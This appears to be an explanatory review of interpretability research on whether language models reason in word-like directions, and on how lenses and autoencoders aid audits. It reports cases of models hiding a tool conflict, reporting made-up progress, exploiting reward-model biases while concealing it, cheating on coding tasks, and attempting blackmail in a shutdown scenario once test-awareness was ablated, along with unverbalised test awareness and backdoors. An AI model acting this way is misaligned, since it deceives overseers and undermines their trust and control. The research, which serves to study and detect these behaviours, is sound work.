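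The part the rebuilder misses may also be important. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. In Claude's two-step reasoning, the word-like part of a concept had most of the effect but held only 10% to 15% of that concept's variance. A description could convey a text's genre, topic and style, score well, and still leave out the one number on which the answer depends. The model may also be unable to put some content into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model trained to behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger, which it may be unable to describe even though other methods can detect it.

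Editing a description tests whether its content affects the model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own activation. The edit changed the rhyme about half the time.

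This edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and making the matching change to the activation, produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't name any odd number, so the description seems to have captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and the experiment didn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

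### Looking for silent working-out

If verbalisers can read a model's reasoning, they should be able to show how the model solves a problem when it doesn't write out any steps. In 2026 researchers tested this with autoencoders for three open models, on about 900 competition maths problems. The models had to answer immediately, and the verbaliser described the activation at the last position before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the descriptions.

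The autoencoder for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, was of little use. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems, with these results:

| What the description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
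| At least a hint of steps leading to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| A reasonably coherent chain of steps | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best descriptions, from a problem about the slope of a line through two points, included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. Most other descriptions mixed a few relevant numbers with many irrelevant ones.

These results have several possible explanations. The models may do little step-by-step reasoning on such problems, or may not have reached an answer by the layer the verbaliser reads. Or the verbaliser may guess the problem and the answer, then make up steps to connect them. That would explain why coherent steps appeared almost only with right answers, since it's easier to make up coherent steps to a right answer than to a wrong one.

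To test the last explanation, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statements alone. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten was about as good, so the reconstruction error can't rule out that the real description was invented too.

The autoencoders were also too imprecise to track small differences between problems. In one test, the researchers varied the price of a can of soup in a single problem. For all three models, the average activation across the versions was closer to each actual activation than the rebuilt activation was, so the formula above would give a score below zero if applied to these versions alone. Gemma's rebuilt activations reflected some of the differences, but the noise was larger than the differences.

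Correcting a description and changing the activation to match sometimes fixed a wrong answer, but almost any disturbance of the activation seems to have worked about as well. In one case, Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). It answered 561 instead of 6. The description suggested that it was looking for a Carmichael number, a special kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of these. After the researchers made their edit, Gemma answered 6. But across 65 problems chosen as good candidates, such edits corrected 11 answers, while edits taken from a different, randomly chosen problem corrected 10.

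An activation oracle for Qwen3 8B produced more fluent solutions. But when it could read the activations over the problem's text, it gave convincing solutions about as often when the target model was badly wrong as when the target model was right. The oracle had probably recovered the problem and solved it itself.

### Checking descriptions in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions were unreliable in their details, so the researchers used them to suggest explanations and tested those explanations in other ways.

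An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In a conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply much more often than any other.

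The model seemed to treat the user as someone whose real language wasn't English. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong confirmation because the search didn't depend on the verbaliser and could easily have found nothing.

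In another case, the model used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how sparse autoencoder features affect an output, supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the feature for the tool's result did. The descriptions also referred to deception when the model gave its answer, but the graph didn't test that.

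It is harder to check whether the model suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and looked for any that showed this suspicion. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one such description, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. Of 50 ordinary coding conversations, two had such a description, and both were about designing evaluations.

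Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measured suspicion or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried. But the same pattern would appear if the verbaliser recovered the text and made its own classification of whether it looked like a test. The researchers also added or subtracted a vector for "this is a test" in the model's activations, and the measured suspicion rose or fell with it. This shows that the descriptions respond to that content when it is present, but not that they always detect it. On an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the model's output expressed suspicion more often than the descriptions did, partly because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

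A separate test shows how information in a verbaliser's own weights can help an audit. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed biases in the systems that score models' answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents investigating this model could identify the cause of its behaviour with an autoencoder, even without access to the model's training data. Some descriptions named the Oxford study. The verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so its weights also contained information about the study. The descriptions were correct, but the verbaliser may have drawn that information from its own weights instead of the activation.

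## Is the verbal format real or an effect of the method?

A verbaliser can name a study it learned about in training, even if the activation contains nothing about that study. The J-lens has no knowledge of its own to add, but it returns a list of tokens whatever format the model uses, because it has one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The evidence for claim C, that models reason silently in directions tied to words, could therefore be partly an effect of the method.

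The argument for a real verbal format has four steps:

1. Each J-lens direction makes the model more likely to say a particular word.
2. The model also uses these directions to reason when it isn't going to say the words.
3. It relies on them more than on other directions that represent the same concepts.
4. The format of its silent reasoning is therefore verbal.

Step 1 is true by construction. The experiments that split concepts into a word-like part and a remainder support steps 2 and 3, at least for Claude. Most of the disagreement is about step 4. The word-like part might matter because the model's format is verbal, or because the model uses a different format that is close enough to words for a few token directions to overlap with it.

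### What the method decides in advance

The essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* objects that Anthropic's whole analysis rests on reportability, including the Jacobians that define the lens. The essay is criticizing the comparison with consciousness, but its objection also applies to the verbal format. A search for directions that make a model say words can only find directions of that kind, so it will miss any reasoning the model does with something like pictures or positions on a curve.

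Some published results seem to depend on using tokens as the unit. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, suggest that this choice inflates the estimate of about 25 active concepts, because several of the tokens may be near-duplicates or name different aspects of one object or scene. In their view, the J-space might be better understood as holding a single state of mind than dozens of separate items. The 25 would then be the number of words needed to approximate that state.

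The apparent preference for English could have a similar cause. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, points out that English tokens may have longer rows in the unembedding matrix, perhaps because they are more common. If the rows for "big" and "大" point in the same direction but the row for "big" is 20% longer, an activation that scores 10 on "大" scores 12 on "big". The English word then ranks higher even though the activation favours neither language. Nanda still thinks the results as a whole suggest that English is Claude's default.

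Improvements to the lens can also make its readouts more readable by design. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which sorts a layer's activations into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each. It combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readouts, and then filters out spurious tokens. Discarding and filtering are bound to make the token lists look cleaner. The J++ lens also finds known intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, which is a better sign of progress because the researchers know from the task which steps to expect.

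The method guarantees only that a readout will consist of tokens, not that the tokens will make sense. Readouts from the first third of Claude's layers are mostly noise, while in the middle layers a few tokens score far above the rest and usually relate to the task. The lens formula doesn't guarantee this change, so the middle layers must contain something that corresponds to words much better than chance.

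An experiment also suggests that a J-lens direction can be more than a tendency to say its word. Dehaene and Naccache describe the experiment, which Anthropic ran after they proposed a test of deliberate control. Claude read a passage that hinted at a concept without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre to suggest France. It then had to name either that concept or something else in the same category.

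Anthropic calls the middle layers where J-lens readouts make sense "workspace layers". Removing the direction for "France" in the later workspace layers made Claude less likely to say the word, as expected, both when it had to name France and when it had to avoid the word. Removing it in the earlier workspace layers hardly affected naming, but Claude failed to avoid the word about five times as often. So in those layers, the model uses the direction to keep track of what it mustn't say. The J-lens selected this direction because strengthening it makes "France" more likely on average, but removing it in the earlier layers made the word more likely when Claude had to avoid it.

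This result strengthens step 2 because the model uses the same direction for something other than speech. It doesn't settle step 4, since a direction that represents the country and lies close to the word would produce the same result.

### Two reasons for a model to use words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers two explanations for why a model might favour verbal representations. The first is that a language model can act only by producing tokens, so whatever it computes has to affect its choice of words eventually. It's therefore convenient to store intermediate results in a format close to the vocabulary, because later layers need to do little translation and the model can easily report what it has stored.

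The second explanation considers the input as well as the output. People take in sights and sounds and produce movements, so the brain has to convert between different formats. A language model mostly takes in text and produces text. If its input and output use the same tokens, the simplest solution may be to use them in between as well.

Both explanations give plausible reasons for a verbal format, but neither shows that one exists. The first also depends on translation taking a lot of computation. Converting one set of directions into another takes only a matrix multiplication, and every layer already contains several. The J-lens itself applies one matrix before the unembedding.

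The format also isn't strictly the output format. Gurnee and colleagues compared each token's J-lens direction with its row in the unembedding matrix. The two are almost perpendicular where the workspace begins, and their cosine similarity rises to about 0.7 over roughly the next fifth of the network. An early workspace layer may therefore have a direction for "spider", but it isn't the direction that makes the last layer output "spider". If the format is verbal, it's verbal in the sense that it has a direction for each word.

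The second explanation seems too broad, because a model can take in and produce text without representing everything in between as words. When an earlier Claude model breaks lines at the right width, for example, it represents the character count as a position on a curve. The explanation works better for content that many different parts of the network share, where a common format is more efficient.

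Some readouts contain ordinary words even when the text doesn't. When Claude reads the raw letters of a fluorescent protein's sequence, the next token to write is another letter, but the J-lens shows words for what the protein does. This example fits two explanations. The model may convert even biochemistry into words, or it may represent the protein in purely biochemical terms and the lens, which can return only tokens, shows the nearest words.

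Further training seems to change which words appear in the readout, in line with what the model has learned to say. Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. Partway through this sentence, the trained assistant's readout showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The earlier model's readout showed "pain", "now" and "feels", as it also did for a safe dose. Both models then gave similar replies, but only the assistant's readout showed words for its reaction while it was still reading.

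### Training a model on what it would say

If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say in a situation should change how it acts there, even if the model never says it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start ten thousand tasks, cut off each transcript at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection of two to four paragraphs applying them to the task. Then they removed the principles and trained the model to write the same reflection from the transcript and question alone. They trained it only on the text of the reflections, not on its actions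 in the tasks.

The tests didn't ask the model to reflect. In the first, the model wrote a progress report for each of 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. Another model graded each report from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The second test gave the model 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user, such as exaggerating legal risks to win larger fees. Lower scores again mean more honesty.

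After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more active in the J-space before the model wrote anything. The researchers selected the ethics and reflection words that had increased most, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second, and removed their directions from both the original and the trained model:

| | Fabricated bug | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
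| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, words removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model, words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the fabricated bugs, training lowered the score by 0.18. With the words removed, the trained model scored only 0.03 lower than the original, so nearly all the benefit disappeared. The second test supports the verbal account less strongly, because about three quarters of the benefit survived. Removing the words raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also made the original model more deceptive, so the gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the remaining benefit may depend on words outside their list or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

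In his review, Nanda praises the technique but considers it weak evidence for the paper's main claims, because many theories of how language models work could have motivated the same experiment. For example, training on thoughtful text about honesty might make a model more honest in general, whatever format it reasons in. The ablation is harder to explain this way, because a general improvement in honesty would not have to depend on these particular directions.

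Still, the ablation may have worked partly by changing how the model writes. Nanda raises this concern about another experiment, in which removing words such as "fake" and "fictional" made Claude less likely to write that it was being tested. Here, most of the improvement on the fabricated bugs came from outright admissions. Removing 176 words about ethics and reflection could make an admission harder to write, and the original model made fewer admissions, so the ablation had fewer to remove. Removing 176 unrelated but equally active words from the trained model would show how much of the effect comes from general disruption. A test scored on an action, such as whether the model deletes the fake bug, would better separate reasoning from wording.

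### Words as an approximation

Nanda accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens can read part of it. But he thinks it very unlikely that the concepts in that memory match tokens one to one. On this view, words are often close enough to the model's concepts to be useful, and the question is why they are so close.

In the review's explanation, each widely used concept needs one standard direction. Any direction would work, as long as all parts of the network use the same one. But the network uses most concepts partly to output their names, which gives the word's direction a small advantage over the others.

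Nanda suggests that training could amplify this advantage. Suppose each training update pushes the shared direction for "basketball" by one unit, with a component of 0.1 along the word's direction and the rest in a random direction. After 100 updates, the components along the word's direction add up to 10. The random parts mostly cancel, leaving a combined length of about √100 = 10, so the result is only partly aligned with the word. After 10,000 updates, the components along the word's direction add up to 1,000, while the random parts have a combined length of only about 100. The cosine similarity with the word's direction is then above 0.99.

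The same arithmetic shows how the match could remain imperfect. Suppose each push also has a component of 0.1 along a second direction, because the model often uses the concept to recognise sports articles without naming the sport. This component adds up as fast as the one for the word, so the shared direction ends up halfway between the two, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to each. The J-lens would still find the concept, but swapping the word's direction would move only part of it. This account explains both why the lens works and why many swaps fail.

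It also allows for differences between models. Nanda and two colleagues had mixed results when they repeated several of Anthropic's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Prompts in several languages | Both reading and swapping the intermediate concept worked |
| Misspelled words | Worked |
| Passages that evoke an unnamed concept | Low scores, but related words ranked well above others |
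| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak effect |
| Two-step questions | Swapping the intermediate worked, but swapping the answer worked at least as well |
| Rhyming couplets and arithmetic | Failed |

The early, middle and late layers were also less clearly divided in Qwen than in Claude, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle. These results suggest that token directions have some role in Qwen's reasoning, but a smaller or less regular one than in Claude. They don't favour the approximation account over a real verbal format, because without more specific predictions, the approximation account can explain almost any mixture of successes and failures.

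It predicts that a vocabulary with more concepts would reveal more of the working memory. The Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" fit this prediction. Nanda's team linked them to Qwen's handling of puns and rhymes, and the review calls them interpretative meta-tokens because they seem to name an operation the model is about to carry out rather than a fact it has worked out.

The team first noticed the four meta-tokens at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". The text reads like prose until that line break, which is the first strong sign of a poem or song. "Song" and "poem" appeared shortly after the meta-tokens. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the meta-tokens became much less common and the genre appeared sooner. The meta-tokens also appeared on crossword clues, quotations without context and a string of random characters, but far less often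 on Wikipedia articles.

Nanda suspects that models without these tokens go through the same state, in which case the vocabulary only determines whether the lens can show it. But Qwen may have this representation because its vocabulary includes the phrase as a unit. To find out, researchers could take a model without such tokens, average its activations at the ends of ambiguous lines, and subtract the average for unambiguous ones. If removing the resulting direction made the model worse at puns, the state would exist without a token.

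### Evidence from units that don't come from the vocabulary

One way to avoid the selection problem is to start from parts of the model that researchers didn't derive from tokens, such as sparse autoencoder features or neurons, and then check whether those parts are verbal.

The features help with a weakness in Anthropic's measurements. Feed-forward parts amplify J-lens directions up to ten times as much as random directions, but this may result partly from how the lens works, rather than from the model treating words specially. The lens finds directions by their effect on the output, and later layers are likely to amplify directions that strongly affect the output.

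The autoencoder learned its features by reconstructing activations, without reference to the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues sorted these features by how word-like they were, meaning how sharply their J-lens readouts peaked on a few tokens. The feed-forward layers amplified the top 1% most, and the bottom half about as little as random directions. Attention heads showed a similar pattern. The heads that specialise in copying the most word-like features amplified and preserved those features better than the corresponding heads did for less word-like ones. So word-like directions tend to be more widely used, even among directions that didn't come from the J-lens.

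In the early workspace layers, though, the most word-like features were amplified even more than the J-lens directions, which suggests to Gurnee and colleagues that these features may be closer to the directions the model uses. This roughly fits Nanda's account, which would predict that the most widely used directions lie near words but that words aren't the best description of them.

Neurons are an even more independent starting point because they are parts of the model itself. Each feed-forward neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Researchers often describe a neuron by the texts that activate it, but those texts can look like a random mixture. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead used the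 J-lens to read what each neuron adds.

Neurons looked much simpler when viewed this way. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the network, which fits the idea of a shared format that many layers can read and write. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

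One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The two have only the name in common, so this neuron seems to write a word rather than a concept. It is the most literal case of a verbal format in any of these studies. However, the neuron is in layer 28 of 32, where the model is already preparing its next token, so it provides little evidence about the layers where most reasoning takes place.

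The 1% figure also measures only how often neurons mix concepts, and a neuron can avoid mixing two concepts even if its output matches no word. The selection problem also returns because Shone and Dunlap read the outputs through the J-lens. It is weaker here because the lens determines only the words assigned to the vectors, while the vectors themselves come from the model.

Anthropic's measurements on Claude seem to conflict with this finding, since feed-forward parts amplified the typical neuron's output no more than they amplified a random direction. The two findings are compatible if only some neurons write widely shared content, because the amplification figure is a median and would not reveal a minority of strongly amplified neurons. The findings also come from different models.

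*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similarly optimistic conclusion by studying neurons' roles in circuits, the groups of components that work together on a task. It found that neurons are sparse and predictable, and that short descriptions fit them well. This supports claim D, that words can express what matters inside the model, more than claim C, because a short description of what a neuron does can be accurate whether or not the neuron works in a format close to words.

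### The comparison with people

Anthropic's researchers took the idea of a workspace from a theory of the human brain, and the theory doesn't require a verbal format. According to Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop it, the brain has many specialised processors for tasks such as vision and movement. A small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once, including those that produce speech, which is why people can report what is in the workspace. So in humans, being able to put a thought into words is a sign that the thought is widely available, but the thought itself need not consist of words.

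The distinction matters for step 4. If the same holds for Claude, representations could be both reportable and important for reasoning because they are widely shared, and their closeness to words could be a side effect.

Other brain research suggests that people can think without language. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues have found that the brain areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little when people do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some people who have lost almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about causes. These findings show that the same system can report in words and reason without them, but they are weak evidence about language models. People also see, move and act without speaking, so Gurnee and colleagues' two explanations would predict that human thought is less verbal than a model's.

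Dehaene and Naccache propose a format between words and pictures. They argue that human thought uses discrete symbols and rules for combining them, which underlie mathematics and music as well as language. They were intrigued that J-space activity is "spiky", with most scores close to average and a few far above, because a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols should show this pattern. But the symbols don't have to be words, and a model with a separate symbol for each concept, only some of which have names, would produce equally spiky readouts wherever its symbols lay near tokens.

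Symbols also need structure, which a list of tokens can't show. A readout of "dog", "man" and "bites" would be the same whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats the J-space as an unordered collection and that the model may connect its concepts in ways the lens doesn't capture. If so, part of the model's format is closer to grammar than to vocabulary, and even a lens with a direction for every phrase would miss it.

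The comparison has suggested at least one useful test of whether the J-space acts as a working memory. Animals and people can link two events that overlap in time without being aware of them, but according to Dehaene and Naccache, linking events separated by a second or two requires awareness. Anthropic tried a version of this with sequences of words in which the first word determined the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent. This suggests that word-like directions help carry information across a gap, though the items to remember were themselves words.

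In people, a thought can persist without being put into words because loops between brain areas keep it active. A standard transformer has no such loops and has to write a token to continue a chain of reasoning beyond its last layer. This is another reason its intermediate results might stay close to words.

### What an image-generating model would show

If models favour words because words are their only output, a model with another kind of output should develop another kind of representation. Gurnee and colleagues predict that language models that can also generate images could develop a visual component in their workspace, but they don't test this.

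Their two explanations make different predictions for models that take in images but write only text. Adding images to the input should leave the workspace verbal if only the output matters, but make it less verbal if the match between input and output matters. The flag experiments in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* show that content from an image can take a word-like form, since changing the word-like components for a country could redirect answers about its capital. But every answer was a word, and the intermediate concepts also had names. A question about the exact arrangement of shapes in a picture would be a better test for visual content.

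Testing an image-generating model with a lens would raise the selection problem again. Some of these models produce images as a sequence of tokens, each representing a small patch. A J-lens for such a model would have directions for patches as well as words, so a list of patches in its readout wouldn't prove that the model thinks in pictures, just as a list of words doesn't prove that Claude thinks in English.

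A fairer test would compare two versions of one model, only one of which had learned to generate images. Both would answer questions that people tend to solve by picturing something, such as which letter a capital N becomes after a quarter turn (Z). The researchers would build a representation of the turned shape without using a lens, by averaging activations over many prompts that lead to the same shape. They would then split it into a word-like part and a remainder, and replace each part with the corresponding part for another shape. If the remainder determined the answer only in the version that generates images, a wider range of outputs would have made the format less verbal.

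The prediction concerns a visual format that many parts of the network can use, so the same swap would also have to change the model's answers to other questions about the shape, such as whether it is symmetrical or how many strokes it takes to draw. Finding some non-verbal content wouldn't be enough, because text-only models already represent line lengths and numbers as positions on curves, apparently for use by specialised parts of the network.

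## What an auditor may conclude from a readout

An auditor, a person or program that checks a model for hidden aims before its release, can use a lens without settling whether the model's format is verbal. The auditor does need to know what to conclude when a word such as "fraud" appears or doesn't appear in the readout.

An auditor can infer a thought from a word in the readout only if the word reflects something the model represents, and not noise or the wording of the prompt. The auditor can test this, because the word suggests a specific hypothesis about a specific position in the text. If a word is missing, the auditor can conclude that the model lacks the thought only if the lens would have shown it. For some content it would not, since Claude can break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the readout. A missing word also doesn't give the auditor anything specific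 to test.

### Hidden aims that appeared as words

The J-lens showed words related to a known hidden aim in one model. The model's developers had trained it to believe that reward models, which score answers during training, have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate. The model catered to these biases and concealed this from users. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes J-lens readouts at the start of the model's answers to three kinds of prompt: unrelated questions ("What is 17 times 23?"), requests that touch on a bias ("Give me a recipe for banana bread"), and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens for all three kinds. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a control model without the hidden aim. The logit lens also found neither word in the model with the hidden aim.

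The control matters because any chatbot might represent rewards when it starts an answer. But the researchers knew which two words to look for, while an auditor who didn't know the aim would have had to notice that those words were out of place in lists that also contained "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot". In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda finds the result very impressive because many researchers had taken a while to discover this aim. He also warns that such training may make a model think about its narrow subject all the time, which would make it easier to read than a model that picked up a bad aim by accident.

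A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers trained it on documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding problems, where it cheated often. When Gurnee and colleagues gave it ordinary coding requests and made its answer begin with "I", the J-lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". A control model showed essentially none of these words. However, the words were already common after the training on documents, before any reinforcement learning. At that stage, they may have reflected what the model had read more than any intention to cheat.

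The lens can also suggest an explanation nobody had in mind. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and instead reported progress it had made up. As Claude read the fabricated results, the readout showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that Claude took the results for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model). Nanda writes that he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on a first reading.

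### Recognising a test

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, and what it writes is a poor guide to whether it has recognised the test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

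Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently recognized a scenario as artificial. The scenario tempts Claude to commit blackmail. Claude has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. Early in the prompt, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional". It showed "leverage" and "scandal" as Claude read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement.

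The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens related to tests and fakes, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. Claude said the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, up from 0. In the other 167 runs it declined, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

The fall from 71% to 3% in runs that mention a test is weak evidence on its own, because removing the directions for these words makes them harder to write. Writing "this is a test" could also influence what Claude does next, so the rise in blackmail might come from the missing sentence rather than a missing thought. But Nanda points out that the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in the 29% of runs (about 52) where it didn't mention a test. At the modified model's rate, we would expect about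 four attempts in 52 runs, with about a 2% chance of seeing none. The edit therefore probably did more than suppress a sentence, unless the runs without a mention of testing differed in some other way, such as coming mostly from one version of the scenario.

The same experiment shows that a model can think about an action without planning to take it. Just before Claude's turn, the readout contained "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but the unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of its 180 runs. Claude had recognised the opportunity for blackmail, but a model about to refuse would recognise it too. An auditor who reported a plan to commit blackmail based on those words would have been wrong.

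### Words that echo the text

"Fictional" is a useful sign of test awareness in a blackmail scenario, but not in a conversation about novels. The word also ranks highly when Claude plays a character on request, where it probably reflects the fact that Claude is speaking as someone else rather than a suspicion that it is being tested.

This matters for automatic monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score for test awareness: the average log-probability that the J-lens gives "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for a hundred unrelated words. They compared it with the verdicts of natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, and found an AUC of 0.853. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. But six of sixteen sets of test prompts scored no higher than ordinary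 conversations with Claude. They suggest that a language model could filter out cases where the topic explains the word.

Agreement between two readouts doesn't show that either is right. Donnelly and colleagues wanted a label that didn't depend on any readout, so they trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations just before the model began to reason, on four sets of prompts:

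| Method | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| J-lens with Anthropic's word list | 0.531 |
| J-lens with the best of the word lists tried | 0.717 |
| Best of ten probes | 0.661 |
| Best activation oracle question | 0.632 |

None of these is reliable, and on one of the four sets all of them were indistinguishable from guessing. The three best figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each winner after seeing the results. However, the symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared mostly on questions that looked like exam questions, and slightly less often on prompts where the original model had remarked that someone might be testing its intentions, so a lens that correctly detected that kind of suspicion would have scored badly here.

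### When no word appears

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch a misaligned model. Well-practised computations can bypass the J-space, so a bad behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might too. A plan whose central idea has no one-token name may not show up clearly in the readout, even if the model represents it.

A behaviour may also be inactive while the auditor is looking. The coding cheat showed no deception words on prompts unrelated to code. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) reports a similar difference between three models trained from the same starting model. One had learned to answer questions about numbers with the former German names of cities, and it also brought up German nationalism unprompted. Its activations seemed to carry something German even on neutral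 prompts. Another had learned to give false answers to trivia questions, and the third to add poison to fish recipes. Neither showed such a signal on neutral prompts.

How a model acquired a behaviour also affects how easily a readout can detect it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give small models harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. On unrelated prompts, activation oracles identified the habit 41% of the time in one group of models, but only 16% of the time in a second group that had learned it by training on the first group's answers. The J-lens showed a similar trend. Habits worked into a model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real model might acquire one,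 were often among the hardest to detect.

These models have only about a billion parameters, and the J-lens may work worse at that size. But the test was easier than many real audits, because the methods could compare each model with the one it came from. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) studied such comparisons for backdoors, which are behaviours that only a secret trigger switches on. Methods that compared activations or outputs worked only when the backdoor left some trace on ordinary text.

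Automated auditors can treat the absence of words from a readout as proof that the model isn't representing something. Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI agent J-lens readouts from the conversation in which Claude replied in Russian to an English message about vodka. The agent found no Russian words in the readout before "vodka" and concluded that Claude had no representation of Russian there. Anthropic's audit with autoencoders had suggested otherwise, so the agent was probably wrong. The agent also saw only one layer, which made it even more likely that the readout missed something.

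A word's absence from a readout is more informative when the same lens shows that word under other conditions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts appearances of 15 English and 35 Chinese words for falsehood among the J-lens's top ten tokens as Qwen3-8B writes, and treats their absence as a sign that the model believes a false statement. If the words appear with one version of a prompt and disappear with another, the lens can evidently show them in this model, so their disappearance is some evidence of belief. The model could still represent its doubts in a way the list doesn't cover.

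### How much a flag or silence should change

A made-up example puts numbers on the difference. Suppose that 10% of the transcripts an auditor examines involve a bad plan. Half of the bad plans have a one-token name, and the lens flags those 60% of the time. It flags the other half only 10% of the time. It also flags 5% of innocent transcripts. For 1,000 transcripts, the expected numbers are:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
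|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plan with a one-token name | 30 | 20 | 50 |
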